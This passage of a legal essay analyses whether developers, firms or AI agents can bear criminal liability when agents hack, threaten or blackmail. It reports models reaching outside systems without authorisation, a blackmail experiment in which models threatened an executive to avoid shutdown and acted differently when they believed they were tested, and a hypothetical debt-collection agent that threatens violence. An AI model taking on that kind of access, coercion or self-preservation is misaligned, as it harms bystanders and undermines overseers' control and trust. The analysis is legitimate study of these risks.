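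Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), argues that a company could be exposed to liability under this provision if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, by the software developer Voss (2026), likewise notes that the Act does not cover negligent hacking.

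Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, though it did so faster than he expected, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to stay where they were. The case therefore helps a prosecutor only if the defendant intended the unauthorised access, even if it did more harm than he intended.

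Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it did not know its models could do such a thing. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, another one is at least "knowing".

The argument works better for future incidents than for those in the table. Most of those happened before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, so the companies could not have learned from it. OpenAI is in a weaker position than the others because in late May, before the Australian and Hugging Face intrusions, one of its teams had seen models reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how far the behaviour went. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not learn of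 the Hugging Face breach until about a week after it happened.

Even a company that has read about every incident may not have the knowledge the law requires. Knowledge requires practical certainty, and being aware that something might happen is only recklessness. Intrusions occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a developer repeated a million such runs under the same conditions, it could expect about 40 more intrusions, and its managers could be practically certain of at least one, though they still wouldn't know which computer a model would enter or when.

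Repetition is even weaker evidence of intent. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in part of the CFAA in 1986 because it did not want to punish people who got into someone else's files by mistake or through carelessness. Kajunju is probably right that another company could no longer claim to be surprised, but that makes the company reckless about access, which the CFAA does not punish. Bills to amend the Act would address this. Under the current wording, the strongest case would be against a developer that saw a model inside someone else's system and let it continue.

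### What the government has said about prosecution

On June 2, 2026, before any of these incidents became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", expressly including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. An executive order cannot create a crime or remove an element from one, so prosecutors still have to prove intent. The wording fits the extortionist who used a coding agent against 17 organisations much better than a developer whose test went wrong.

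Officials' later statements also focused on intent. At a congressional hearing in September, FBI Director Kash Patel called the autonomous attacks "the new frontier". He said the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models to commit crimes, and should not punish those who built something lawful that a criminal then altered. This distinction does not cover the companies in the table, which built their models lawfully but whose models no criminal had altered. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with the technology who broke the criminal law.

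An August 2025 speech by Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, is consistent with these statements. Just Security quotes him as saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He was talking about cryptocurrency software, but added that the law is technology neutral.

The FBI had not announced an investigation when Tucker's article appeared on September 24, and Johnson's article of October 2 still treats charges against the companies as hypothetical. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that if an escaped agent caused substantial damage, the Justice Department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. A test case is less attractive here because the intrusions have so far caused limited damage and OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the investigation.

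### The blackmail experiment

Models have attempted blackmail as well as hacking without instructions. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new plans. No instruction mentioned blackmail, but many of the models wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

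Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions not to misuse personal information reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Anthropic later reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and the Claude models that followed did not blackmail anyone in this test.

The main objection is that the setting was contrived. The researchers put the threat of shutdown and the affair close together in a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no real case. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. The model may behave worse when it thinks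 the stakes are real, which would be alarming, or the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. The gap also makes the later scores of zero less reassuring, because newer models are better at recognising tests.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone, though it is good evidence that a model can choose a threat to pursue an ordinary goal. That possibility matters more to the criminal law than the percentages, because any developer or operator who has read the results will find it harder to deny being aware of it.

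If a human employee had sent the same email, the best charge under the *Model Penal Code* would be criminal coercion. Section 212.5 covers someone who threatens to expose a damaging secret to unlawfully restrict another's freedom of action. A federal extortion charge under § 875(d) would also be possible if the email crossed a state line, but a prosecutor would have to argue that cancelling a shutdown is a "thing of value". English blackmail fits less well because the demand was not for money or property.

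Each of these offences requires a purpose, and in the experiment no human had one. The company that ran the agent was trying to turn it off, and its executive was the victim. The developer may have known that its models sometimes behaved like this in tests, but awareness of a risk is not a purpose to coerce. If the executive's spam filter had caught the email, nobody would have been frightened either.

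### Deliberate ignorance

A prosecutor who cannot show that a manager knew what an agent was doing might argue that the manager deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court held that a person is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The manufacturer in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

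Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies the idea to an organisation that gives a capable agent a vague goal and avoids asking how it gets results. Suppose three debtors complain to the firm in Case 3 about violent calls, and a manager responds by deleting the recordings and telling staff not to listen to new ones. A jury could treat him as knowing about the calls.

Willful blindness can replace knowledge of an existing fact, such as what an agent has been telling debtors this week. It does not easily cover what the agent may do next month, and it does not replace an intent to extort. It also requires a company to suspect what is in its logs and avoid reading them for that reason, so failing to read millions of logs is not enough. OpenAI's monitoring may have been inadequate, but the company was running it and eventually acted on its alerts.

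### Dogs, cars and recklessness

American courts have some experience with owners and manufacturers who did not want the harm, in cases where recklessness is enough for liability. In 2001 two large Presa Canario dogs belonging to Marjorie Knoller and her husband killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. According to Just Security, the dogs had threatened people and animals or been out of control in about 30 earlier incidents. Several people had told Knoller to muzzle or train them, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them.

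A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that the crime requires awareness of endangering another person's life, and that awareness of a risk of serious injury is not enough. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Knoller had the required awareness, and another judge reinstated the murder conviction the following year.

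The dogs can be compared to AI agents because they acted on their own and their owner wanted nobody dead. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer quoted by Tucker, makes a similar comparison to a tiger whose owner leaves the cage unlocked. The case against Knoller was strong because she had been warned about these two dogs and this kind of attack. A firm would be in a comparable position if it had received 30 complaints about its own agent threatening debtors, but not if it had only read about other companies' agents.

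*Knoller* also illustrates that recklessness is not enough for an attempt conviction. If Whipple had got through her door in time, Knoller could not have been guilty of attempted murder, because she did not intend to kill.

Companies have been harder to convict. In 1978 three teenagers died in Indiana when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car's fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew the design was dangerous and had put costs first. A jury acquitted the company in 1980, but the verdict gives manufacturers only limited reassurance. The relevant Indiana law was newer than the car, so the trial was largely about whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or recall the Pinto in the weeks before the crash. The judge also let the case go to a jury, so a manufacturer can face trial for a homicide that nobody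 at the company wanted.

The Uber case is closer to one involving an AI agent. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, although Voss notes that investigators had found that the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

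Prosecutors could point to a specific failure by Vasquez because she was not doing the one job she had. Uber's failings were spread across engineers and managers who had each made a small part of the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in Vasquez's position, who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. A debt-collection firm could put someone in the same position by paying them to approve thousands of an agent's messages a day. In Case 3 nobody had that job, so there is no obvious person to charge.

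The argument that OpenAI was reckless relies partly on a study of the same hacking test, published in May 2026, which Voss points out was co-written by OpenAI staff. In the study, models often succeeded by attacking weaknesses other than the ones assigned, and the company's usual filters blocked every attempt to exploit a weakness. OpenAI then ran the July test without those filters. The study is evidence that OpenAI knew its models might take unexpected routes, but choosing another weakness in a practice target is very different from attacking another company.

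Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* gives the best defence, which is that removing a car's brakes for a crash test is not a crime. Developers have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to isolate its models. But the comparison depends on how well the test is contained. After July 2026, a developer that ran the same test with the same containment would have a much weaker defence.

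Even then, prosecutors would need an offence for which recklessness is enough. Someone died in all three of these cases, and the law of homicide and endangerment covers reckless conduct, but the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access and the law of extortion do not.

### When the company is the defendant

In the United States, prosecutors can charge a company itself with a crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), a railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The Supreme Court held that the railroad was guilty too, because companies act only through their agents. The modern rule makes a company liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly to benefit the company.

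The AI agent in Case 3 would meet both conditions if it were an employee. It was collecting a debt, which was its job, and the firm stood to gain. Just Security predicts that courts will start asking whether an AI system acted within the scope of its "employment". But Peterson and Nolette, citing a 2009 appeals court decision against Philip Morris, point out that corporate liability depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". If no employee committed a crime, there is no crime to attribute to the company.

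Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Voss reports, adds that the analogy may fail even on its own terms. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's models fall somewhere between the two, because they were pursuing the goal the company had set by means it had forbidden. American courts have often held companies criminally liable for employees who broke company rules while trying to help the business, so if a human debt collector had made the call in Case 3, the firm might still be criminally liable despite a rule against threats.

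Another approach is to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to combine the knowledge of several bank employees, none of whom may have known everything about a customer's unreported cash withdrawals. This could matter to a developer if one team has seen alarming behaviour and another approves the next test. Combining knowledge helps a prosecutor prove what the company knew, but it cannot create an intent that no employee had. The court in the Philip Morris case doubted that prosecutors could establish an intent to deceive by combining fragments held by different people.

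Other countries attribute crimes to companies differently, but most of their rules also start with a person.

| Country | Rule | What it would need in Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| England | A company is guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority | A guilty senior manager |
| England | A large organisation is guilty if an associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures | A guilty employee, subsidiary or contractor |
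| Australia | Prosecutors can prove a company's intent by showing a corporate culture that tolerated the offence | Forbidden conduct by an employee, agent or officer |
| Germany | Authorities can fine a business owner who negligently fails to supervise, if proper supervision would have prevented an offence | An offence within the business |

The German rule comes closest to fitting an AI agent, because it punishes failure to supervise and negligence is enough. The penalty is an administrative fine, since Germany does not convict companies of crimes. It is unsettled whether a threat that no human intended counts as an offence within the business.

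Australia's rule matters in practice because OpenAI's models entered Australian government systems. Under that rule, a corporate culture that tolerated intrusions could establish the company's state of mind. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model is an "agent" as the code uses the word, or that an employee's decision to run the test was itself the unauthorised access.

### The answer in Case 3

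On the facts as given, nobody in Case 3 has committed extortion or blackmail in either country. The firm wanted its money, but no one there wanted to use threats to get it. No one has made a criminal threat under § 875(c) or section 181 of the Online Safety Act either, because no one had noticed a particular risk of one. The case against the developer is weaker still, since it did not choose the task or deal with the debtor. An American court cannot convict the firm through its employees if none of them is guilty.

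In England, one offence may still apply to the firm. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it is a crime for a trader to use an aggressive commercial practice, which can include threatening a consumer to make him pay. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the firm knew about the threat, or that the firm or the agent intended it. The firm would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions, so the trial would focus on its testing and filters. The offence protects only consumers, so it might not apply if the debtor had borrowed the money for his business.

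If the firm's filter had blocked the message, even that charge would probably fail, because the debtor would never have faced any pressure.

Small changes to the facts could make an employee or the firm guilty. An employee who had told the agent to frighten debtors into paying could be guilty of making a threat, and of extortion if he meant the agent to threaten violence. In the United States, the firm could be guilty through a manager who ignored a complaint and was himself guilty of making the next threat.

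Where none of this happened, the debtor's most realistic remedy in the United States is a civil claim, which often requires proving only negligence. Peterson and Nolette expect the authorities to rely on civil law too while criminal law adapts. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

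## Can an AI system itself have criminal intent?

Nobody at the firm in Case 3 wanted to threaten the debtor, but the agent chose a threat from many ways of getting him to pay. If that choice could count as criminal intent, it would supply the mental state the case has lacked so far, although no human held it. Prosecutors in the United States and England cannot charge an AI system with a crime, because the law treats it as property. Idaho and Utah have also passed laws denying AI legal personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026).

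The question matters most for attempt and conspiracy. When someone dies, a prosecutor can start from the death and ask who was careless, but a failed plan may have caused no harm, and the conduct may look innocent to anyone who does not know its purpose. The computer scientist Hal Ashton calls offences like this "why-crimes". One of his examples is spoofing, which American law defines as placing a market order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Traders lawfully cancel orders all day, and recklessness is not enough for the offence. If a bank's self-taught trading program places and cancels thousands of orders without being told to, a regulator has to ask what the program was trying to do to determine whether any spoofing took place.

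Conspiracy depends even more on intention. Suppose AI agents run by two firms exchange messages and settle on a plan to defraud a customer. Two people who did the same would be guilty in England as soon as they agreed. But there are no human conspirators here, and if a filter blocks the plan, there is no victim.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument, which Krook summarises, runs roughly as follows:

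1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control or predict it.
2. Nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

The first premise is too strict if it means predicting the exact act. A firm that knows its agent tends to threaten people can be reckless without knowing whom it will threaten next, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be reckless without knowing which neighbour it will bite. The gap is therefore narrower than the argument implies for crimes of recklessness, but it is wider for attempts because better prediction doesn't close it. A manager who correctly predicts that the agent may threaten a debtor still does not intend the threat.

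Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "Hard AI Crimes" only for cases where an AI system does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable person is to blame. They expect these cases to be rare, because somebody will almost always have used the system as a tool or taken a culpable risk. In one example, two expert programmers each write sound code for a self-driving car, but the two pieces interact in a way neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, and the car deliberately drives into people wearing striped shirts.

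A court may also be unable to trace the behaviour to any contributor because there are too many, as with software that thousands of volunteers wrote. Or each contributor may have been careless in a way too trivial to punish. Abbott and Sarch largely set aside cases where a guilty person exists but the police cannot find him, since that problem is much older than AI.

### Hallevy's three models

In a 2010 article, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy made the best-known case for convicting AI systems. He set out three models of liability, and only the third makes the AI system itself a defendant.

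In *perpetration through another*, a human uses the AI system to commit a crime and is guilty under the rule of innocent agency, as in Case 2.

The *natural and probable consequence* model comes from the law of accomplices. *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) illustrates it with a bank robbery in which one robber shoots a guard. The others had not agreed to any killing, but under this doctrine they are guilty of it if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Hallevy applies the same idea to a user who plans one crime with an AI system that then commits another. He would also hold programmers and users liable for foreseeable crimes when they had planned none, but only for offences that require no more than negligence.

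This model is of little use in Case 3, because the firm planned no crime and negligence is not enough for extortion or for an attempt at any crime. The doctrine also has weaker legal support than Lagioia and Sartor suggest. They attribute it to English law, but the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. The *Model Penal Code* does not adopt the doctrine either.

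Under *direct liability*, the AI system itself is guilty. Hallevy imagines an autopilot whose task is to complete a mission. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, and the software treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. The argument for convicting it has three premises:

1. Anyone or anything that satisfies every element of an offence can be guilty of it.
2. An AI system can satisfy both the conduct element and the mental element.
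3. The law already convicts corporations, so a defendant need not be human.

Hallevy concludes that "there is no substantive legal difference" between convicting corporations and convicting AI systems, in a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, rivers and companies, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person. In the United States, prosecutors usually establish a company's guilt by attributing an employee's crime to it, so corporate liability doesn't show that an entity can be guilty when no human is.

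Ying Hu, who also defends criminal liability for some robots, answers that a company can act for reasons of its own. Its internal rules for making decisions turn what its staff do into the company's act, and Hu thinks the algorithms a robot uses for moral decisions could do the same for the robot. Her proposal covers only robots that make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to people and act without immediate supervision. Australia's rule on corporate culture is closer to her view of a company than the American rule is, but Australian law still requires an employee, agent or officer to have carried out the forbidden conduct.

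### Whether an AI system can meet the elements

Lagioia and Sartor examine Hallevy's second premise most closely. They start with conduct, which they think is easy to establish because the actus reus is an outward event, and software can delete a file or buy illegal drugs.

A program called the Random Darknet Shopper once bought ten ecstasy pills. Its artist creators gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend at random on a hidden online marketplace. In 2014 a Swiss exhibition displayed the pills with its other purchases, including fake designer jeans and a set of fire-brigade master keys. The authorities seized the program and the pills but later dropped the case, because the public interest in the questions raised by the artwork justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs. The program was a weak candidate for criminal intent because it picked its purchases at random and was not trying to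 buy drugs in particular.

Lagioia and Sartor look for awareness and intention as the mental element. They break awareness into perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and predicting what will happen next. A chess program does something like all three when it reads the board and works out its opponent's likely replies.

Lagioia and Sartor take their account of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intention as a commitment to a plan. A person may want to spend the same evening in London and in Los Angeles, but cannot sensibly intend to do both. Some software follows this model and stores its beliefs, goals and plans separately. If a user asks such a program to find the cheapest copy of a song within fifteen minutes, it searches, forms a belief about which seller is cheapest and adopts a plan to buy from that seller. Lagioia and Sartor think it is meaningful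 to say that this program intends the purchase.

Most current agents do not have this structure. They rely on language models, which don't store goals in a labelled place where an investigator could look them up. Many write out a plan before they act, and a court could read it, but the plan may omit whatever actually produced the behaviour. Lagioia and Sartor suggest proving intention by inspecting the system, by having it report its own states, or by presuming that it intended the likely results of what it knowingly did. They warn that a system might give false reports if the truth would interfere with its goals.

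Criminal responsibility also requires a defendant who can recognise and respond to reasons. Lagioia and Sartor compare an AI system to a "partial psychopath", someone who understands rules and penalties and adjusts his behaviour to them but feels no moral reason to obey. Courts generally hold such people responsible. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighed the risk against the goal. It fits the comparison quite well if its words reflected how it reached its decision.

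Lagioia and Sartor conclude that some AI systems could meet the mental requirements for crime, but they describe punishing AI systems as "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative under the present circumstances". They still think the law should distinguish between a medical robot that kills a patient because it did not know of an allergy and one that knew of the allergy but gave the drug anyway to save money. Compensation alone would not make this distinction. If a nurse caught the second robot in time, there would be no harm to compensate.

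### What the agent in Case 3 was trying to do

Ashton's definitions of intent, drawn from English and American criminal law, can be used to test an agent for intent without deciding whether it is conscious. Under his definition of *direct intent*, an agent intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause the result, and aims at it. The result does not have to be likely, so a sniper who takes a very long shot still intends to hit his target.

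The first three conditions are fairly easy to apply to the threat in Case 3. The agent could have sent a polite reminder or offered to accept instalments. It reads the debtor's replies, so it can infer whether he is afraid. Its plan or its earlier messages may show that it expected a threat to frighten him.

Ashton suggests testing for an aim by asking what the agent would have done if its action could not have produced the result. Investigators could rerun a copy of the agent with one fact changed. For example, they could tell it that the debtor knows about cloned voices and would not be frightened by one. If the agent then offers instalments instead of making a threat, the prospect of frightening him must have affected its original choice. In another run, they could tell it that the debtor has already paid. If it then sends no threat, it was not pursuing fear for its own sake.

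Together those results would suggest that the agent used the threat as a means. Ashton counts a result as intended if it is a necessary step towards something the agent directly intends, and criminal courts apply the same rule to people. For example, a man who bribes a mayor in order to expose corruption still intends to corrupt the mayor.

| Result | Its place in the agent's plan | Ashton's category |
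|---|---|---|
| The debtor pays | It is the goal the firm set | Direct intent |
| The debtor fears violence | The message works by frightening him | Intended as a means |
| The relative is upset about the impersonation | It is almost certain once he hears of it, but does nothing to bring in the money | Oblique intent |
| The debtor crashes his car in a panic | It is possible but unlikely, and does not help | None |

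Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain. The debtor's fear would be such a side effect if it made no difference to the agent's choice. For example, the agent might have copied the wording from messages that had often led debtors to pay, and been ready to send it even if it had predicted that this debtor would not be afraid. If the agent made no prediction about fear, none of the definitions would cover the debtor's fear. This is a real possibility for software that learns purely by trial and error, because it may learn which actions succeed without any model of why.

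The test has practical problems. An agent may give different answers on different runs, and it is unclear how a court should treat one that drops the threat in seven runs out of ten. The agent may also behave differently if it detects an investigation, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggested. And "necessary" has to mean necessary to the plan the agent chose, because a threat is never the only way to collect a debt.

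If the tests came out as described, a human debt collector with the same plan would have the intent that extortion requires. If a filter caught his message after he pressed send, he would be guilty of attempted extortion. The agent did the same thing with what Ashton would call the same intent, yet under existing law probably no one could be charged with an attempt. Ashton's definitions identify the wrong, but he acknowledges that they do not settle who should be held responsible for it.

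They can also be too broad. Ashton suggests that releasing a program with a fixed disposition to commit a crime in certain circumstances may already be an attempt in England. But the Criminal Attempts Act also requires an act more than merely preparatory, and the program has probably not done such an act before those circumstances arise.

### Whether to punish the machine

Abbott and Sarch ask whether punishing an AI system would be justified even if it could be guilty. In their theory, punishment must do more good than harm, must not exceed what the offender deserves, and must be better than the alternatives. They think punishing AI could pass the first two tests. It could discourage developers and users from releasing dangerous systems, because they might lose them, and it could express public condemnation of what happened to the victim. They think it fails the third test because modest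 changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with less disruption.

One objection to punishing a machine is that it does not understand that it has done wrong. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, argues that AI lacks the self-awareness and free will on which blame depends. Sachoulidou's description of AI as able to perform only one or a few specific tasks is now dated, but an agent can be good at many tasks and still not be a fit object of blame. Lagioia and Sartor would reply that courts convict partial psychopaths even though they feel no guilt. The comparison is imperfect because a psychopath knows what it is like to be hurt or locked up and has a life that prison interrupts, and nobody has shown that this is true of an AI debt-collection agent.

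Another objection is that there is nothing to punish, because an AI system has no body to imprison and no money of its own. Lagioia and Sartor suggest letting AI systems hold funds from which courts could take fines, or banning the systems from a marketplace. But a fine would influence an agent only if someone had built it to protect its balance, and the money would ultimately come from its owner. A regulator could order a firm to retrain the agent or switch it off without first convicting the software. Abbott and Sarch use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition of punishment, which requires a measure to be normally unpleasant for the offender, so retraining may not qualify.

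It is also hard to say which machine committed the crime. The firm's agent may be one of thousands of copies of the same model running at once for different customers, and the copy that threatened the debtor may have stopped running when it finished the task. Punishing that copy would achieve nothing, while withdrawing the model would affect thousands of people whose agents had caused no harm. A defender of punishment could reply that the copies share whatever disposition led to the threat, so preventing more threats requires correcting all of them. That is a good reason for a product recall, but a recall doesn't require finding the product guilty of a crime. Copies also complicate conspiracy, because if two instances of one model agree on a fraud, a court would have to decide whether they count as two parties or one.

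The most serious worry is that convicting an AI system would protect the people who made and used it. A company might willingly enter a guilty plea for its software, pay a modest fine and release a new version the next week. Hallevy answers that his three models can apply together, so convicting an AI system need not excuse anyone, just as convicting a company does not excuse its directors. He is right in principle, but prosecutors have limited time and would be tempted to stop after a conviction that required no proof of any manager's state of mind.

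Abbott and Sarch add that punishing AI could harm innocent people connected with the system and could encourage claims that something with legal duties must also have rights. Krook also finds it unsatisfying to hold agents themselves responsible, mainly because it is impractical.

### Able to intend, but not to be blamed

A middle position holds that an AI agent can intend a crime but should not be punished for it. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor moved the debate in this direction in *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), where they ask how to deter the AI system when no human is to blame.

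The underlying idea comes from the economics of crime, in which a purely self-interested offender commits a crime if the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a debtor owes $2,000 and a threat raises the chance of payment from 30% to 60%. The threat is then worth $600 to the agent. If the authorities detect one threat in ten, the penalty must exceed $6,000 to outweigh that gain. But the agent's designer can make the agent count the penalty for every threat, detected or not. A penalty of just over $600 would then be enough, and nobody would have to collect it, since it is only a number in the agent's calculation.

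The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project develops a similar "AI deterrence formula" within a broader theory. According to the project, legal scholars have reached a stalemate because they insist on classifying everything as either a person or a thing. Its own argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI agent can pursue its goal by deliberately doing something that would be a crime for a human.
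2. Like a young child, it can intend an act without deserving blame for it.
3. Only those who deserve blame should face punishment.
4. Therefore the only candidates for punishment are people who failed to build in a way of obeying the law, or who carelessly handed their tasks to the agent.

This argument fits the older law quite well. In England, a nine-year-old who pockets a toy in a shop may mean to take it, although he is too young to be guilty of theft. Investigators can also use the argument to describe what the agent in Case 3 was doing without implying that it should be prosecuted.

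The deterrence formula is less convincing for current agents. It depends on the agent recognising a threat as a crime and comparing plans by expected value, but many agents built on language models do not calculate expected values. An agent that learns from penalties may also learn to phrase its threats so that the penalty does not apply. It also seems odd to weigh threats of violence against a penalty at all, since a large enough debt would make a threat worthwhile. Lagioia and Sartor describe agents that instead treat legal rules as fixed limits, although they note that such an agent might refuse to cross a solid line in the road even to avoid hitting pedestrians. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, likewise argue for designing agents to obey the law.

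The last step of the Max Planck argument also needs new law in many cases, because carelessness is not enough to make someone guilty of an attempt. Legislators would have to make it an offence to run an agent without adequate safeguards.

### Judging the people instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that liability should not depend on what an AI program actually intended. In their view, the law makes liability depend on a defendant's actual thoughts mainly to protect human freedom. Their example is *Counterman*, where the Supreme Court required recklessness to avoid deterring lawful speech. They reason that an AI program has no liberty to protect and that the threat of prosecution cannot deter it from speaking.

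They propose two rules. The first is that courts should presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions when a legal test requires intention. The second is that the people who design and run the program should have to show reasonable care when the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor. They argue that nobody should be held to a lower standard of care because they replaced an employee with software.

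That last principle is attractive, and it explains what seems wrong in Case 3. A human collector who threatened the debtor could go to prison and make the firm criminally liable, whereas the firm may now avoid both by using an agent. But the program's lack of liberty cannot justify imprisoning a manager, who does have liberty to lose. Convicting him of making a threat because of ordinary carelessness would apply a standard that *Elonis* rejected for the federal threats statute. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is much stronger in the two areas they work through, defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is damages. The proposal does not help if the filter blocks the message, because a negligence claim normally requires harm.

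Mukherjee and Chang use the agent's behaviour as evidence about people. Their legal fiction of "operational agency" treats how a system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it makes predictions as a proxy for foresight, and how its safeguards work as a proxy for the standard of care. They then use a diagram to trace how developers, businesses and users contributed to what happened. They compare this approach with Roman law, under which a slave could not be sued but a master might have to pay for the slave's business dealings.

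In Case 3, investigators might find that the firm rewarded the agent only for money collected, that its trial runs had predicted higher payments after frightening messages, and that it had installed no check for threats. These findings would not make the agent guilty, but if managers had seen the trial results, that would be strong evidence that they knew of the risk. Examining a firm's records could also help a careful firm, whose records would show that it had tested for threats and blocked the ones it found.

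An agent's determination to collect a debt is only a limited proxy for human intent. It shows what the firm asked for, not that anyone at the firm wanted violence threatened. It can support an inference about a manager's state of mind, but it cannot replace the intent that an attempt requires. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and none is a prosecution for attempt. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a related approach, listing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It applies them to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider, which are also civil cases.

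In some cases, the agent's behaviour will look intentional but there will still be no guilty human. Sachoulidou thinks criminal law can accept this gap where people could not have foreseen the harm, because it was never meant to punish every injury and convicting whoever happened to be nearby would be worse. As an alternative, Sachoulidou discusses an endangerment offence, which would punish someone for releasing a learning system without sufficient safeguards, whether or not it did any harm. Lagioia and Sartor also suggest making it an offence to create or deploy a criminal AI system.

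Such an offence would not depend on what the agent intended, and it could apply before anyone received a threat. Sachoulidou warns that it might discourage useful research and criminalise too much conduct. It would also need careful drafting for the version of Case 3 in which the firm's own filter blocks the message. If the law treated every blocked threat as proof of danger, it would punish firms whose filters worked.

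## What do deepfake and impersonation laws add?

An offence of releasing an agent without adequate safeguards is still mostly a proposal. The AI offences that legislatures have created so far deal mainly with fake images and voices, and they assume that a human makes or publishes the fake or poses as someone else. The man in Case 1 was already guilty of extortion and fraud under statutes that don't mention AI, so a new law adds something only if it covers conduct that the older laws don't.

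| Law | Forbidden conduct | Mental state | Threats | Attempts | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Publishing certain intimate images online, real or fake | Knowing publication; for adult victims, intent to harm or actual harm | Yes, as a separate offence | No | Fakes posted for strangers, with no demand |
| 18 U.S.C. § 912 (US) | Posing as a federal officer or employee, and acting as one or demanding something | Knowing pretence; courts disagree about intent to defraud | No | No, but a failed demand is enough | Nothing specific to AI |
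| New Jersey (2025) | Creating deceptive audio or video for use in a crime, or using it | Unlawful purpose | No separate offence | Yes, under general state law | Liability once the clone exists |
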